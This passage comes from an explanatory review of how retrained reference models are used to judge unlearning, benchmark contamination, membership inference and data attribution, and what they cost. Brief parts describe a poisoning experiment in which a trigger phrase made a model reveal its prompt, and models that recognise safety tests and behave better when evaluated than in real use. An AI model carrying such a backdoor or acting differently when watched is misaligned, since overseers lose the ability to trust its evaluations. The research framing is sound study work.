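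Their references illustrate all three. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about images, 100 of which formed the forget set. The original models answered 95% to 100% of the forget set correctly, and the reference models, which had never trained on those questions, still answered 77% to 85% correctly. Each reference was a single model fine-tuned with one seed on the other 900 questions. It made the same eight passes through its data as the original, so it had 10% fewer updates.

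Duplicates in the data can invalidate the reference if nobody checks for them. The benchmark MMBench has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, because it repeats questions with the answers reordered. Khan and colleagues found that a random split left copies of about half of the forget questions in the retain set. A model retrained on that set would have trained on many of the questions it was supposed to lack.

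They therefore set conditions that an experiment must meet before anyone interprets its unlearning scores. The retain set must not contain copies of any forget question. The original model must score at least 15 percentage points higher than the reference on the forget set, and within 3 points of it on the retain set. Another benchmark failed because the two models scored only 18.9% and 6.2% on the forget set, which left little for an unlearning method to remove. The scoring and the code need checking too. A lenient scoring rule shrank one gap from 18 points to 4, and a model mistakenly trained for only one pass over the data memorized almost nothing, although the run finished without an error.

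The conditions don't make the reference unique. Among 170 unlearned models that still performed well on the retain set, 132 were closer to the reference than the original model was when compared by accuracy, but 159 were farther away when compared by internal activations. Researchers who claim to have moved a model closer to the reference therefore need to specify the measure.

The three reasons support describing a reference fully, but they don't justify abandoning it. In a further experiment, Khan and colleagues took questions that unlearned models now got wrong and reordered the answers. The models answered 25% of these questions correctly in every new order. The retrained model managed only 6% on the same test, and without that comparison the 25% would be hard to interpret.

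### What a study has to state

For someone else to build the same reference, a study needs to state:

- the rule for what it removed, including how it treated near-copies and paraphrases, and what a search for leftovers found
- what filled the gap, with the number of steps, the passes over the retained data and the source of any new data
- the starting checkpoint, the stages it ran again, and what happened to the optimizer state and the learning-rate schedule
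- whether later data came from the original record or from the altered model
- the number of seeds, and whether the original and retrained models had the same initial weights and data order
- how both models scored on the forget set and the retain set before any unlearning

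## How much did seeing the test change a benchmark score?

A search of the training corpus can show that test questions leaked, but measuring how many points they added requires a retrained reference or a substitute for one. A common substitute is the model's score on the questions that didn't leak. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) calls the difference between the full score and this clean score the "estimated performance gain". Suppose 300 of 1,000 questions leaked, and a model answers 90% of those and 70% of the rest correctly. Its full score is 76%, so the estimated gain is 6 points. But if the leaked questions were easier, the model might have answered 90% of them correctly without training on them, in which case the true effect would be zero. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can show only a correlation. To measure an effect,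 researchers have to control which questions the model is trained on.

### Adding test questions on purpose

An early experiment of this kind used GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained it from scratch on the original corpus, on the corpus plus the test texts, and on the corpus plus the test texts, prompts and answers. Averaged over three seeds, the scores on a reading test were 9.1, 9.8 and 11.5 out of 100, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.6 between seeds. All three versions scored about 23% on MMLU, a four-choice exam on which guessing would average 25%, so the model was too weak for this exam to measure much effect from seeing the test.

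In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters. They divided questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into groups with the same mix of benchmarks, kept one group out of the training data, and inserted the others between 4 and 144 times. The model's score on the held-out group shows roughly how it would have scored on the other groups if it hadn't seen them, so one training run can measure the effect of several levels of contamination. This works only if seeing one question doesn't help the model answer another, so they removed near-duplicates.

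| Parameters | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

These models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, called the "Chinchilla" amount after an earlier model. Developers now usually train for much longer, and the effect of contamination then fades. For the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount, but made no detectable difference at 15 times that amount. In another run, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the copies during one early stretch and then continued with fresh text. After five Chinchilla amounts of fresh text, even 144 copies no longer affected accuracy. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead,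 some of the effect remained.

They also inserted four benchmarks, four times each, into the training data of a partly trained copy of OLMo-7B, a much larger model. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, that gain had shrunk by 87%, to about 2 points.

Part of the explanation is that weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. By step $t_2$, the share that remains of an update from step $t_1$ is

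$$\prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1-\gamma_i\lambda),$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a $\lambda$ of 0.1, for example, 100,000 steps leave about 5%. By this reasoning, Bordt and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first tenth of its training data. The estimate is rough because early data also influence later updates, which the product ignores, though in their experiments models forgot even faster than it predicts.

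The effect also depends on the form of the test. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) used competition mathematics problems, which require a model to write out a solution. They trained models of up to 344 million parameters, with a separate model for each number of copies of the test in the training data. Ten copies hardly changed the scores, while about 100 copies raised them close to the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training tokens. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised solutions without learning to solve the problems.

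### Contamination late in training

Test questions added in the last stage of training are not diluted by later data. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) deliberately added test sets to the final stage for one version of their French-English models, called Garlic. The cleaner version, Pepper, was trained on some benchmarks' training questions but not their test questions. From Pepper to Garlic, the MMLU score rose from 52.0% to 64.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 52.2% to 79.8% for the 24-billion-parameter model. Pepper is only an approximate reference, because Garlic branched off from an earlier Pepper checkpoint and then trained on a different data mixture.

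Training on the answers raised scores less than one might expect. For the 8-billion-parameter model, test data had to make up 16% of the final mixture before its average score matched that of Qwen-2-7B, a strong competitor. The same model's score on CareQA, a medical benchmark, rose from 39.4% to 56.3% even though Godey and colleagues had left that test out of the mixture. The model may have learned some medicine from the other tests, or simply become better at multiple-choice questions. Either way, training on some tests can raise scores on others, so an unseen test isn't always a clean baseline for measuring the effect of contamination.

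Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can score much higher after fine-tuning on leaked questions. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions from a stronger model. Training without any test questions raised its average accuracy on six science and mathematics benchmarks by 11.3 points, to 38.4%. When the training data also included half of the benchmark questions, average accuracy reached 47.2%, another 8.8 points higher. Including those questions raised the average for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 7.4 points.

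Wang and colleagues then continued training with reinforcement learning on clean questions. Contamination detectors became less accurate, but the contaminated Qwen model still scored 5.0 points higher than one that had been clean throughout. A leak can therefore raise the score even when it is hard to detect. The OLMo experiment shows that a known leak may add very little.

### LeakScale: making exposure a controlled variable

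Real test questions are hard to use in these experiments because a model may know the answers from elsewhere. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this by inventing answers that nobody could know or work out. Each task is a short program with one missing value. For example, a Python program might list all records above a threshold, with 3, 5, 7 and 9 as the options for the missing value. The task also shows a meaningless key, and a private list sets which of the four values is correct for that key.

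The experiment has four steps:

1. A program tries each option on hidden test data. Singh keeps the task only if the assigned value passes every test and each of the others fails at least a quarter of them.
2. Singh divides the tasks into two balanced halves, A and B. There are 1,024 tasks in Python and 1,024 in the database language SQL.
3. For each half, Singh trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights for an existing model. Adapter A sees each answer from half A 64 times, in two formats, and none from half B. Adapter B gets the reverse. Both also train on the same unrelated material.
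4. Both adapters answer every task 16 times.

The effect of exposure is then the average, over all $N$ tasks, of

$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{f=1}^{N}\big(\bar Y_{f,\text{exposed}} - \bar Y_{f,\text{unexposed}}\big),$$

where $\bar Y_{f,\text{exposed}}$ is the accuracy on task $f$ of the adapter that saw its answer, and $\bar Y_{f,\text{unexposed}}$ that of the other adapter. Each adapter serves as the other's reference. Since both had the same amount of extra training, the difference doesn't come from extra training in general, and since both answer the same tasks, it doesn't come from one half being easier.

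| Model | Language | Unexposed | Exposed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | +3.2 points |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | +7.2 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | +10.7 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | +4.3 points |

Rewording a leaked test doesn't reliably remove the advantage of having seen it. The effect was between 3.2 and 10.3 points after Singh reworded the tasks, and between 2.8 and 5.6 points after the data fields were renamed. All four 95% intervals exclude zero. This seems to contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, whose models lost the whole advantage when the wording changed. The difference may come from the tasks, since those models had to reproduce a whole solution, whereas in LeakScale the key stays the same in every version and the model only has to pick one of four values.

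The sizes of these effects depend on the design. Singh ran the adapters at 28% to 44% of full strength and trained only one per half, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs. In this design, a model without exposure can only guess, whereas on a real benchmark it might already know the answer. LeakScale is good evidence that exposure alone can raise a score, but it doesn't justify subtracting 3 to 11 points from scores on other benchmarks.

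### Correcting a score without a second run

A developer who prepares before training can estimate the effect on an ordinary benchmark with a single model. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose inserting some test questions into the training data a known number of times and keeping others out. After training, the developer calculates a membership inference score for each of these questions. Because the developer knows which ones it inserted, it can fit a curve that converts the score into a probability of contamination. It then applies the curve to the rest of the benchmark, where it doesn't know which questions leaked.

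Let $y_i$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ the probability that the question leaked. The simpler correction gives less weight to questions that probably leaked:

$$\hat\mu_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i (1-p_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}.$$

The other also uses $c_i$, an estimate of how likely the model would have been to answer correctly without the leak. The developer gets it from another language model's confidence in the right answer. The combined correction is

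$$\hat\mu_{\text{combined}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[p_i c_i + (1-p_i)\,y_i\big].$$

Wei and colleagues tested these formulas on two 8-billion-parameter models, only one of which had trained on test questions. They repeatedly drew 500 MMLU questions, 30% of which had leaked, and compared each estimate with the clean model's score.

To see how the correction works, suppose the clean model would answer 56% of the questions correctly. The contaminated model gets 196 of the 350 clean questions right, and all 150 leaked ones, for a score of 69.2%. Say the curve gives each leaked question a probability of 0.85 and each clean one 0.65. The second figure is high because a question inserted once looks almost the same as one the model never saw. The weighted estimate is

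$$\frac{0.35 \times 196 + 0.15 \times 150}{0.35 \times 350 + 0.15 \times 150} = \frac{91.1}{145} \approx 62.8\%.$$

If $c_i$ is 0.56 for every question, the combined formula gives 196 correct answers among the clean questions and $150 \times (0.85 \times 0.56 + 0.15) = 93.9$ among the leaked ones, or 58.0% overall. The accuracy and probabilities are hypothetical, but they produce errors close to those in the simulations with heavily repeated questions.

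| Estimate | Score in the example | Error in the example | Typical error in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 69.2% | 13.2 points | 13.1 points |
| Weighted | 62.8% | 6.8 points | 6.4 points |
| Combined | 58.0% | 2.0 points | 1.8 points |

The correction works less well when the leak isn't random. When the hard questions leaked, the uncorrected score was off by 29.2 points and the combined estimate was still off by 15.4. When the easy questions leaked, the uncorrected score was off by only 0.5 points, and the correction increased the error to 11.2. A developer who knows nothing about which questions leaked can't tell which case applies. The simulations also covered only exact copies of the questions, not paraphrases.

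The developer could instead keep the spare questions out of training and use them as a new test. At an accuracy of 56%, about 60 new questions give a standard error of 6.4 points, and about 760 give 1.8. The weighted correction needs only about ten spiked questions, so it is a good choice when spare questions are scarce. The combined correction needs several hundred spiked questions to estimate $c_i$ well, and a new test with that many questions is nearly as accurate.

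### Why membership tests need a baseline

Spiking provides something that outsiders usually lack, which is questions whose status they know. An outsider may notice that a model finds a test question unusually easy to predict, but some text is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it. For a question $x$, let $T(f, x)$ be a measurement on the model $f$, such as its loss, and $R$ the range of values that count as a sign of training. The test's false positive rate is

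$$\Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus x)}\big[T(f, x) \in R\big].$$

This probability is about models trained *without* $x$. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can calculate it for a large commercial model, because outsiders don't know the rest of the training data and can't afford to retrain.

Many researchers have used newer text as a substitute, since a model can't have trained on an article that appeared after its training ended. But older and newer articles differ in other ways. For example, an article about a 2023 referendum reveals its date. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that a classifier can use such differences to sort the two groups without using the model at all. A membership test may then appear to detect training when it has only detected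 the date.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found in *OLMo-Detect* that four of eight earlier benchmarks for membership tests relied on date cutoffs. They built a benchmark in which seen and unseen texts match in wording and, where possible, in date and quality. A classifier that used only the words scored 0.50, no better than chance, which suggests that the matching worked. The best membership tests scored just 0.68. When the seen and unseen texts didn't match, scores moved by as much as 0.42.

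Pooling weak signals from many questions helps, but auditors still need similar, unseen questions for comparison. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods that judge whole datasets, which were right in 201 of 335 cases. One method worked well on small datasets when the comparison questions were of the same kind, but raised false alarms when they differed. An auditor can check for such differences by running the same test on a model with entirely different training data, as *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does for models of tables. If that model also appears to have seen the questions, the signal comes from the text itself.

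A benchmark's author can also build in a baseline before publication. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a code to the text. If the author picks the code at random from 1,000 possible codes, a model that wasn't trained on the text has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning that code the highest probability, so that result is strong evidence that the text was in the training data.

### Fresh questions or a retrained model?

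A user choosing between models wants to know how well each will do on new problems. If unseen questions that match the old ones are available, testing the models on them is better for this purpose than comparing each with a retrained reference. A real skill is equally useful to the user whether the model learned it from leaked questions or from a textbook, but a retrained reference would count a skill learned from leaked questions as an effect of contamination and subtract it.

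The main problem is making the new questions as hard as the old ones. Suppose a model scores 80% on the old test and 70% on the new one. If models trained before the old test was public score 4 points lower on the new questions, about 4 of the 10 points probably reflect difficulty and 6 reflect contamination. This assumes that the extra difficulty affects older and newer models equally, which may not be true. Later models can also train on the new questions once they are published, so someone has to keep writing more or keep the questions private.

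A retrained reference is more useful for deciding whether a published score was inflated, or for testing a correction method, as the paired models did for spiking. For most other purposes, retraining would be expensive and would teach us less than a good set of new questions.

### When a model learns to recognise a safety test

Safety evaluations are an exception, because fresh questions may not be enough. Many of these evaluations put a model in a scenario, such as one where it could cheat without being caught, and record what it does. There may be no answer to memorise, but if the training data include published scenarios and articles about them, the model may learn to recognise when someone is testing it and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

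A test's scenarios can affect a model even if they are left out of its training data because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, publishing a text can influence other text in the training set. So the forget set for a safety evaluation would also have to include papers, news stories and online discussions about the evaluation.

Wei and colleagues treat any improvement on questions the model never saw as ordinary generalisation that needs no correction. That is reasonable for mathematics, but in a safety evaluation, generalising from published scenarios to new ones could itself make the score misleading. A model might behave safely in 95% of published scenarios, 94% of new ones in the same style, and 80% of similar situations in real use. Comparing the published and new scenarios would suggest that contamination added one point, but the evaluation would overstate the model's safety in real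 use by 15 points.

None of the experiments above measured this effect, so its size is unknown. Retraining the model without any text about safety testing could show how much of such a gap comes from recognizing the test. But a developer deciding whether to release the original model would learn more from testing it in scenarios that look like ordinary use and don't resemble the published ones.

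## What retraining costs and what can stand in for it

A retrained reference can cost anywhere from a few dollars to several hundred million, depending on the model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train and cost about $490 million. It got the same figure whether it priced those hours from rental prices or from depreciation and electricity. The number of hours is less certain, because it comes from vague public statements by xAI.

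### The price of one run and of many

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula that can also price much smaller runs:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{C}{F \times u \times 3600} \times p,$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $F$ the chip's peak speed in operations per second, $u$ the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and $p$ the price of a chip for an hour. By a common rule of thumb, $C$ is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 1.5 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens therefore needs about $1.9 \times 10^{21}$ operations. On chips with a peak speed of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$, at 25% of that speed and $2 an hour, the run takes about 2,100 chip-hours and costs $4,200. Denain and Wu's ranges for $u$ and $p$ are wide enough to halve this figure or multiply it by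 two and a half.

Smaller effects take more runs to detect. Given the spread between seeds that Kim and colleagues measured in small language models, detecting a 0.01 change in loss takes 12 runs, half of them without the data, and detecting a 0.001 change takes 1,024. The table uses the same spread for every model size, but nobody has checked whether it holds for large models.

| Model | One run | 12 runs | 1,024 runs |
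|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters, 2.5 billion tokens | $4 | $50 | $4,300 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, 210 billion tokens | $4,200 | $51,000 | $4.3 million |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | $1.6 million | $19 million | $1.7 billion |
| Grok 4 | $490 million | $5.9 billion | $500 billion |

A university group can afford a full distribution of the smallest models and a dozen of the next size. At 8 billion parameters, a company could afford one reference, but a dozen would be hard to justify for a single question. At the scale of Grok 4, only one reference is plausible. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known AI data centre has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. If all of that capacity were available, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about a week, and 1,024 repetitions would take 19 years.

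A leading developer could afford an extra run at this scale, though it would be expensive; outsiders could not. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that about 10% of this went to the final training runs of released models. Repeating every final run once would have added about a tenth to that bill. The shares were about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about twenty times the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

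In a 2024 study, Epoch AI found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that they would cost over a billion dollars by 2027. It now puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a successor to Grok 4 trained a year later would cost about $1.7 billion.

An outsider who doesn't know the procedure $A$ or the dataset $D$ can't build $A(D \setminus S)$ at any price. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which 80 came out without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models.

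### Ten experiments in one run

One way to reduce the compute needed is to run several experiments in the same training run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk trained a new version of OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens. They changed 3.7 billion of those tokens, or 1.8%, to carry out ten experiments. The original model was trained on the same data in the same order apart from these changes, so it could serve as the reference without another run. They also trained versions with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

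| Experiment | Tokens changed | Result in the 1.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark contamination | 106 million | 4 copies of a question added about 1 point to accuracy, and 144 copies added 19 |
| Passages never seen word for word | 1.1 billion | The model completed 74.4% of them exactly |
| Poisoning | 235 million | A trigger phrase made the model reveal much more of its prompt |
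| Planted strings | 246 million | Strings of rare tokens were the easiest to memorise |
| Forgetting curves | 19 million | The effect of a batch peaked just after training on it, then faded |
| Invented facts | 26 million | The model answered 25% of questions about them correctly |
| Mathematics problems | 180 million | The model solved some problems with more steps than any in its training data |
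| Watermarks | 210 million | A test could still detect marked text at the end of training, most easily if it came late |

The other two experiments used MUSE's news articles and random replacements for ordinary text. Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five gave qualitatively the same result.

The contamination experiment shows that such a replication can confirm a pattern without confirming the exact numbers. Bordt and colleagues had found much larger effects in a model of similar size, but the new model was trained on seven times the Chinchilla amount of data, which gives contamination more time to fade. Even so, its effects are smaller than those the earlier study found at eight times the Chinchilla amount.

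Another advantage of a planned run is that the data can be adjusted during training, as happened with the invented facts. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the facts and changed how often they appeared in the next stretch of data. The final probability was 0.05, against a target of 0.08. With separate runs, finding the right frequency would have taken a series of guesses.

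### Do the experiments interfere with one another?

Ten experiments in one run give the same answers as ten runs only if they don't affect one another. Let $Y_i$ be the outcome of experiment $i$, with a superscript listing the experiments in the run. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if

$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \overset{d}{=} Y_i^{\{i\} \cup T}$$

for every experiment $i$ and every set $T$ of the others. In words, adding other experiments must not change the distribution of the outcome. Checking every combination of ten experiments would take 1,024 training runs, so they used a shortcut:

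1. They took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B after 210 billion tokens.
2. They trained it for a few more steps with the data from one experiment making up about 1% of the text.
3. They measured the outcomes of all the experiments, not only that one.
4. They repeated this for each experiment, and once with all the data together.

To see whether the method can detect interference, they first tried it on benchmarks that probably overlap. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no significant interference among their own experiments. The method wasn't suitable for the experiment on passages never seen word for word, so the evidence of that experiment's independence is weaker. The changes also left the model's general ability nearly intact, since it scored 55.15% on 10,000 benchmark questions unrelated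 to the experiments, compared with 55.51% for the original.

Training for a few steps from a late checkpoint can't reveal interference that builds up slowly over a whole run. It is probably enough for experiments as different as invented facts and trigger phrases, but a model's tendency to say it doesn't know the answer could plausibly be affected by several kinds of inserted data at once. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour.

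The approach can't show what would happen if a whole topic were missing. Removing all of biology would alter a large share of the corpus and much of the model's general knowledge, so every other experiment in the run would measure its effect on a different model. The approach also can't separate several causes of one overall trait. A run can include a thousand invented facts and leave out a thousand similar ones, so researchers can compare the two sets within the same model. But the model has only one overall tendency to flatter its users, and if ten changes might have affected it, researchers can't tell from a single run which of them did. Finally, researchers have to plan the experiments before training begins, so the method can't help explain a model that already exists.

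### Smaller models and later starting points

Developers can also retrain a small model and assume that a large one would respond the same way. Results from the four model sizes in *Train Once, Answer All* show that this assumption can mislead. The effect of contamination grew with model size, so a small model would have understated it. On the mathematics problems, models with 546 million parameters or more gained some ability to reason, but the one with 179 million did not. A developer who tested only the smallest model would have concluded that 180 million tokens of mathematics did not improve reasoning. The prompt-extraction attack, however, worked even at 179 million parameters.

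A positive result in a small model is therefore more informative than a negative one. Training models of several sizes helps, because a steady trend is a better basis for prediction than a single result, but an ability could still appear only at a larger size.

Retraining from a late checkpoint keeps the model at full size and shortens the run. Suppose a document appears 100 times, spread evenly through the training data. Restarting at the 90% mark saves nine-tenths of the compute, but the model has already trained on 90 copies, so the comparison measures only the effect of the last ten. That effect could be close to zero if the model had already memorised the document, even though removing all 100 copies would have changed the model a great deal.

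This problem does not arise if the suspect data first appear after the checkpoint, as they did when Li and colleagues removed a backdoor by repeating only the fine-tuning. A leading developer should easily be able to afford to rerun one late stage, but public accounts of a company doing so in 2025 or 2026 and comparing the two models are hard to find. Most of the controlled comparisons come from researchers who planted the suspect data themselves, so it is hard to judge how often a rerun would explain a problem that arose by accident.

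### Predicting retraining for many questions at once

MAGIC predicts the effect of retraining on one chosen output very accurately, but each further output needs another backward pass through the whole training run. Each pass, called a replay, takes about as much compute as training, so applying MAGIC to 500 outputs takes roughly the compute of 500 training runs.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of replays. The paper arranges the influences in a matrix $Y$ with a row for each output, or query, and a column for each training example. MAGIC computes one row per replay. Because differentiation is linear, a replay can instead start from a mixture of queries with weights $z$ and return the same mixture of rows, $z^\top Y$.

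Replaying mixtures of rows saves work if the rows have a lot in common. If two rows are (4, 2) and (2, 1), one replay of their sum gives (6, 3), and the rows are two thirds and one third of it. If they are (4, 0) and (0, 2), the sum is (4, 2), and no multiple of it matches either row. Chen and colleagues replace each row with the closest combination of the mixtures they have measured. Finding that combination takes an extra forward pass through training for each replay, so a tenfold cut in replays reduces the total work by less than a factor of ten.

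They offer two ways to choose the mixtures. MAGE minimises the total squared error in $Y$, which gives more weight to queries with large influences. SPELL gives every query equal weight, which suits the linear datamodeling score because that score is an average over queries. They tested both on an image classifier with 10 million parameters and a language model with 92 million, using 500 queries each. The table gives SPELL's score when they removed a random 1% of the training data and compared the predictions with 300 retrained models.

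| Replays | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (exact, MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

With a tenth of the replays, SPELL scored less than two-fifths as high as the exact method. It still did better than the alternatives at the same budget, such as random mixtures, which scored 0.25 and 0.32. MAGE reproduced the matrix more closely but predicted the retrained models less well, scoring 0.24 and 0.30.

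So the method is useful to someone who needs rough answers about hundreds of outputs. Anyone who mainly cares about 50 particular outputs would do better to use the 50 replays on those, which would give near-exact answers. The savings are also unproven at larger scale. The language-model test covered only fine-tuning on 2,048 examples from a fixed checkpoint, and both experiments fixed all the random choices in training.

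### Imitating retrained models by unlearning

Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, use unlearning to stand in for retraining. Their question is which group of training images, such as a class or an artistic style, contributed most to a picture from an image generator. Answering it by retraining takes another model for every group. GUDA instead starts from the full model and unlearns one group at a time. For a generated image $x$, the influence of group $k$ is

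$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x; \theta_{\text{full}}) - \mathrm{ELBO}(x; \theta_{-k}),$$

where $\theta_{-k}$ is the model after unlearning that group. The ELBO is a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability that a model gives an image, so a large difference suggests that the model needed the group to explain the picture.

They first tested this on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with 2,048 generated images and one retrained model for each missing class.

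| Method | Agrees with retraining on the most influential class | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| GUDA with ReTrack | 72.7% | 2 hours |
| GUDA with ESD | 61.9% | 1.6 hours |
| DAS (adds up scores of single images) | 71.6% | 35 hours |
| CLIPA (visual similarity) | 66.2% | Under a minute |
| Retraining | – | 208 hours |

GUDA was about 100 times faster than retraining, but it didn't reproduce the full ranking. Across all ten classes, its rank correlation with retraining was only 0.27. It also only modestly outperformed a simple search for similar images. Some of the disagreement with retraining may come from the seed, since retraining with a different seed might also have changed the ranking somewhat.

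Results differed by 11 points depending on the unlearning method. ReTrack trains the model to treat a noisy picture from the forgotten class as if it came from similar pictures in the retain set. The full version is equivalent on average to training on the retain set alone. Murata and colleagues use a faster version that drops a correction term and uses only the nearest pictures, so the equivalence is no longer exact.

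Murata and colleagues' second test used artistic styles and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. For the reference, a late-checkpoint proxy, they fine-tuned the model on 60 styles, then repeated the fine-tuning without one of them. GUDA picked the same top style as the reference for 45.6% of images, compared with 33.8% for visual similarity and about 6% for guessing among 16 styles. It took 9 hours instead of 46. The original model's training data probably included similar art, so the comparison shows the influence of the fine-tuning images, not of everything the model had learned about the style.

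### Tests without a retrained model

Other researchers try to judge unlearning without building or imitating the reference. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, start from the idea that training on a group of images leaves a shared trace in how the model responds to them. They split a sample from the forget set into two halves and compute

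$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\mathrm{Tr}(KHLH),$$

where $n$ is the number of images in each half, $K$ and $L$ are tables of how similar the model finds the images within each half, and $H$ subtracts the averages. They shuffle one half 200 times to get a distribution of values. The sample counts as unseen if its distribution is closer to that of images known to be outside the training data than to that of images known to be in it.

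They tried this on CIFAR-10 classifiers after unlearning a random tenth of the training images.

| Model | Accuracy on forgotten images | Success of a membership attack | Samples judged unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 93.3% | 0.30 | 94% |
| Random relabelling | 98.6% | 0.29 | 83% |
| SalUn | 98.5% | 0.29 | 52% |
| Unroll | 99.2% | 0.30 | 4% |

The membership attack couldn't distinguish these models, while the new test clearly exposed Unroll. But the new test gave random relabelling a fairly good result, even though the model it produced was 5 points more accurate on the forgotten images than the retrained model. A model can therefore lose the trace this test measures and still keep information about the images.

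There is also a question of what the test detects. Because the two halves contain different images, paired at random, the average over all possible shuffles is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(KH)\,\mathrm{Tr}(LH)}{(n-1)^3},$$

which depends only on how spread out the model's responses are within each half. The test may thus be picking up a difference in spread, and an unlearning method could change the spread without removing much else. The auditor also needs samples known to be inside and outside the training data, which usually only the developer can supply.

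Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, propose a test for language models that a company has fine-tuned from an open model. The open model never saw the company's data, so it resembles the retrained reference, except that it also lacks the retain set. They estimate the effect of the retain set from validation questions that neither model has trained on. For each set of questions, they measure how confident both models are in the words that carry the answer, and take the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two distributions of confidence. The corrected gap is

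$$S_{\text{corrected}} = S_f - \min(S_v, S_f),$$

where $S_f$ is the gap on the forget set and $S_v$ the gap on the validation questions. If they are 0.35 and 0.30, the corrected gap is 0.05. As in TOFU, the result is a p-value, and a high one counts as successful unlearning.

On TOFU, retrained models scored at least 0.90, while none of six unlearning methods scored above 0.0001 with any model or forget set. The result differed noticeably from a direct comparison with the retrained model in only one of 200 trials with different validation questions.

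The correction can still miss a failure, because the statistic ignores whether confidence rose or fell. Suppose fine-tuning on the retain set makes a model more confident on the validation questions, with a gap of 0.30. If unlearning then damages the model so that it becomes *less* confident on the forget set, also with a gap of 0.30, the corrected gap is zero and the model passes. The test also works only for fine-tuning data, because the open model has already been trained on the documents in the pretraining corpus.

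### When one stand-in checks another

GUDA uses unlearning to estimate the influence of data, while *Attribute-to-Delete*, by Georgiev and colleagues, uses attribution to guide unlearning. Both approaches make sense as long as researchers finally check the results against retrained models. Without that check, each method could confirm the other's mistakes.

For example, suppose a group of documents raised a model's score by 10 points, and an unlearning method removes only 6 of those points. An attribution method that compares the original model with the unlearned one will report an influence of 6 points. If the developer judges the unlearning by that figure, it will appear complete even though 4 points of influence remain, because the estimated influence and the measured removal both come from the same unlearned model.

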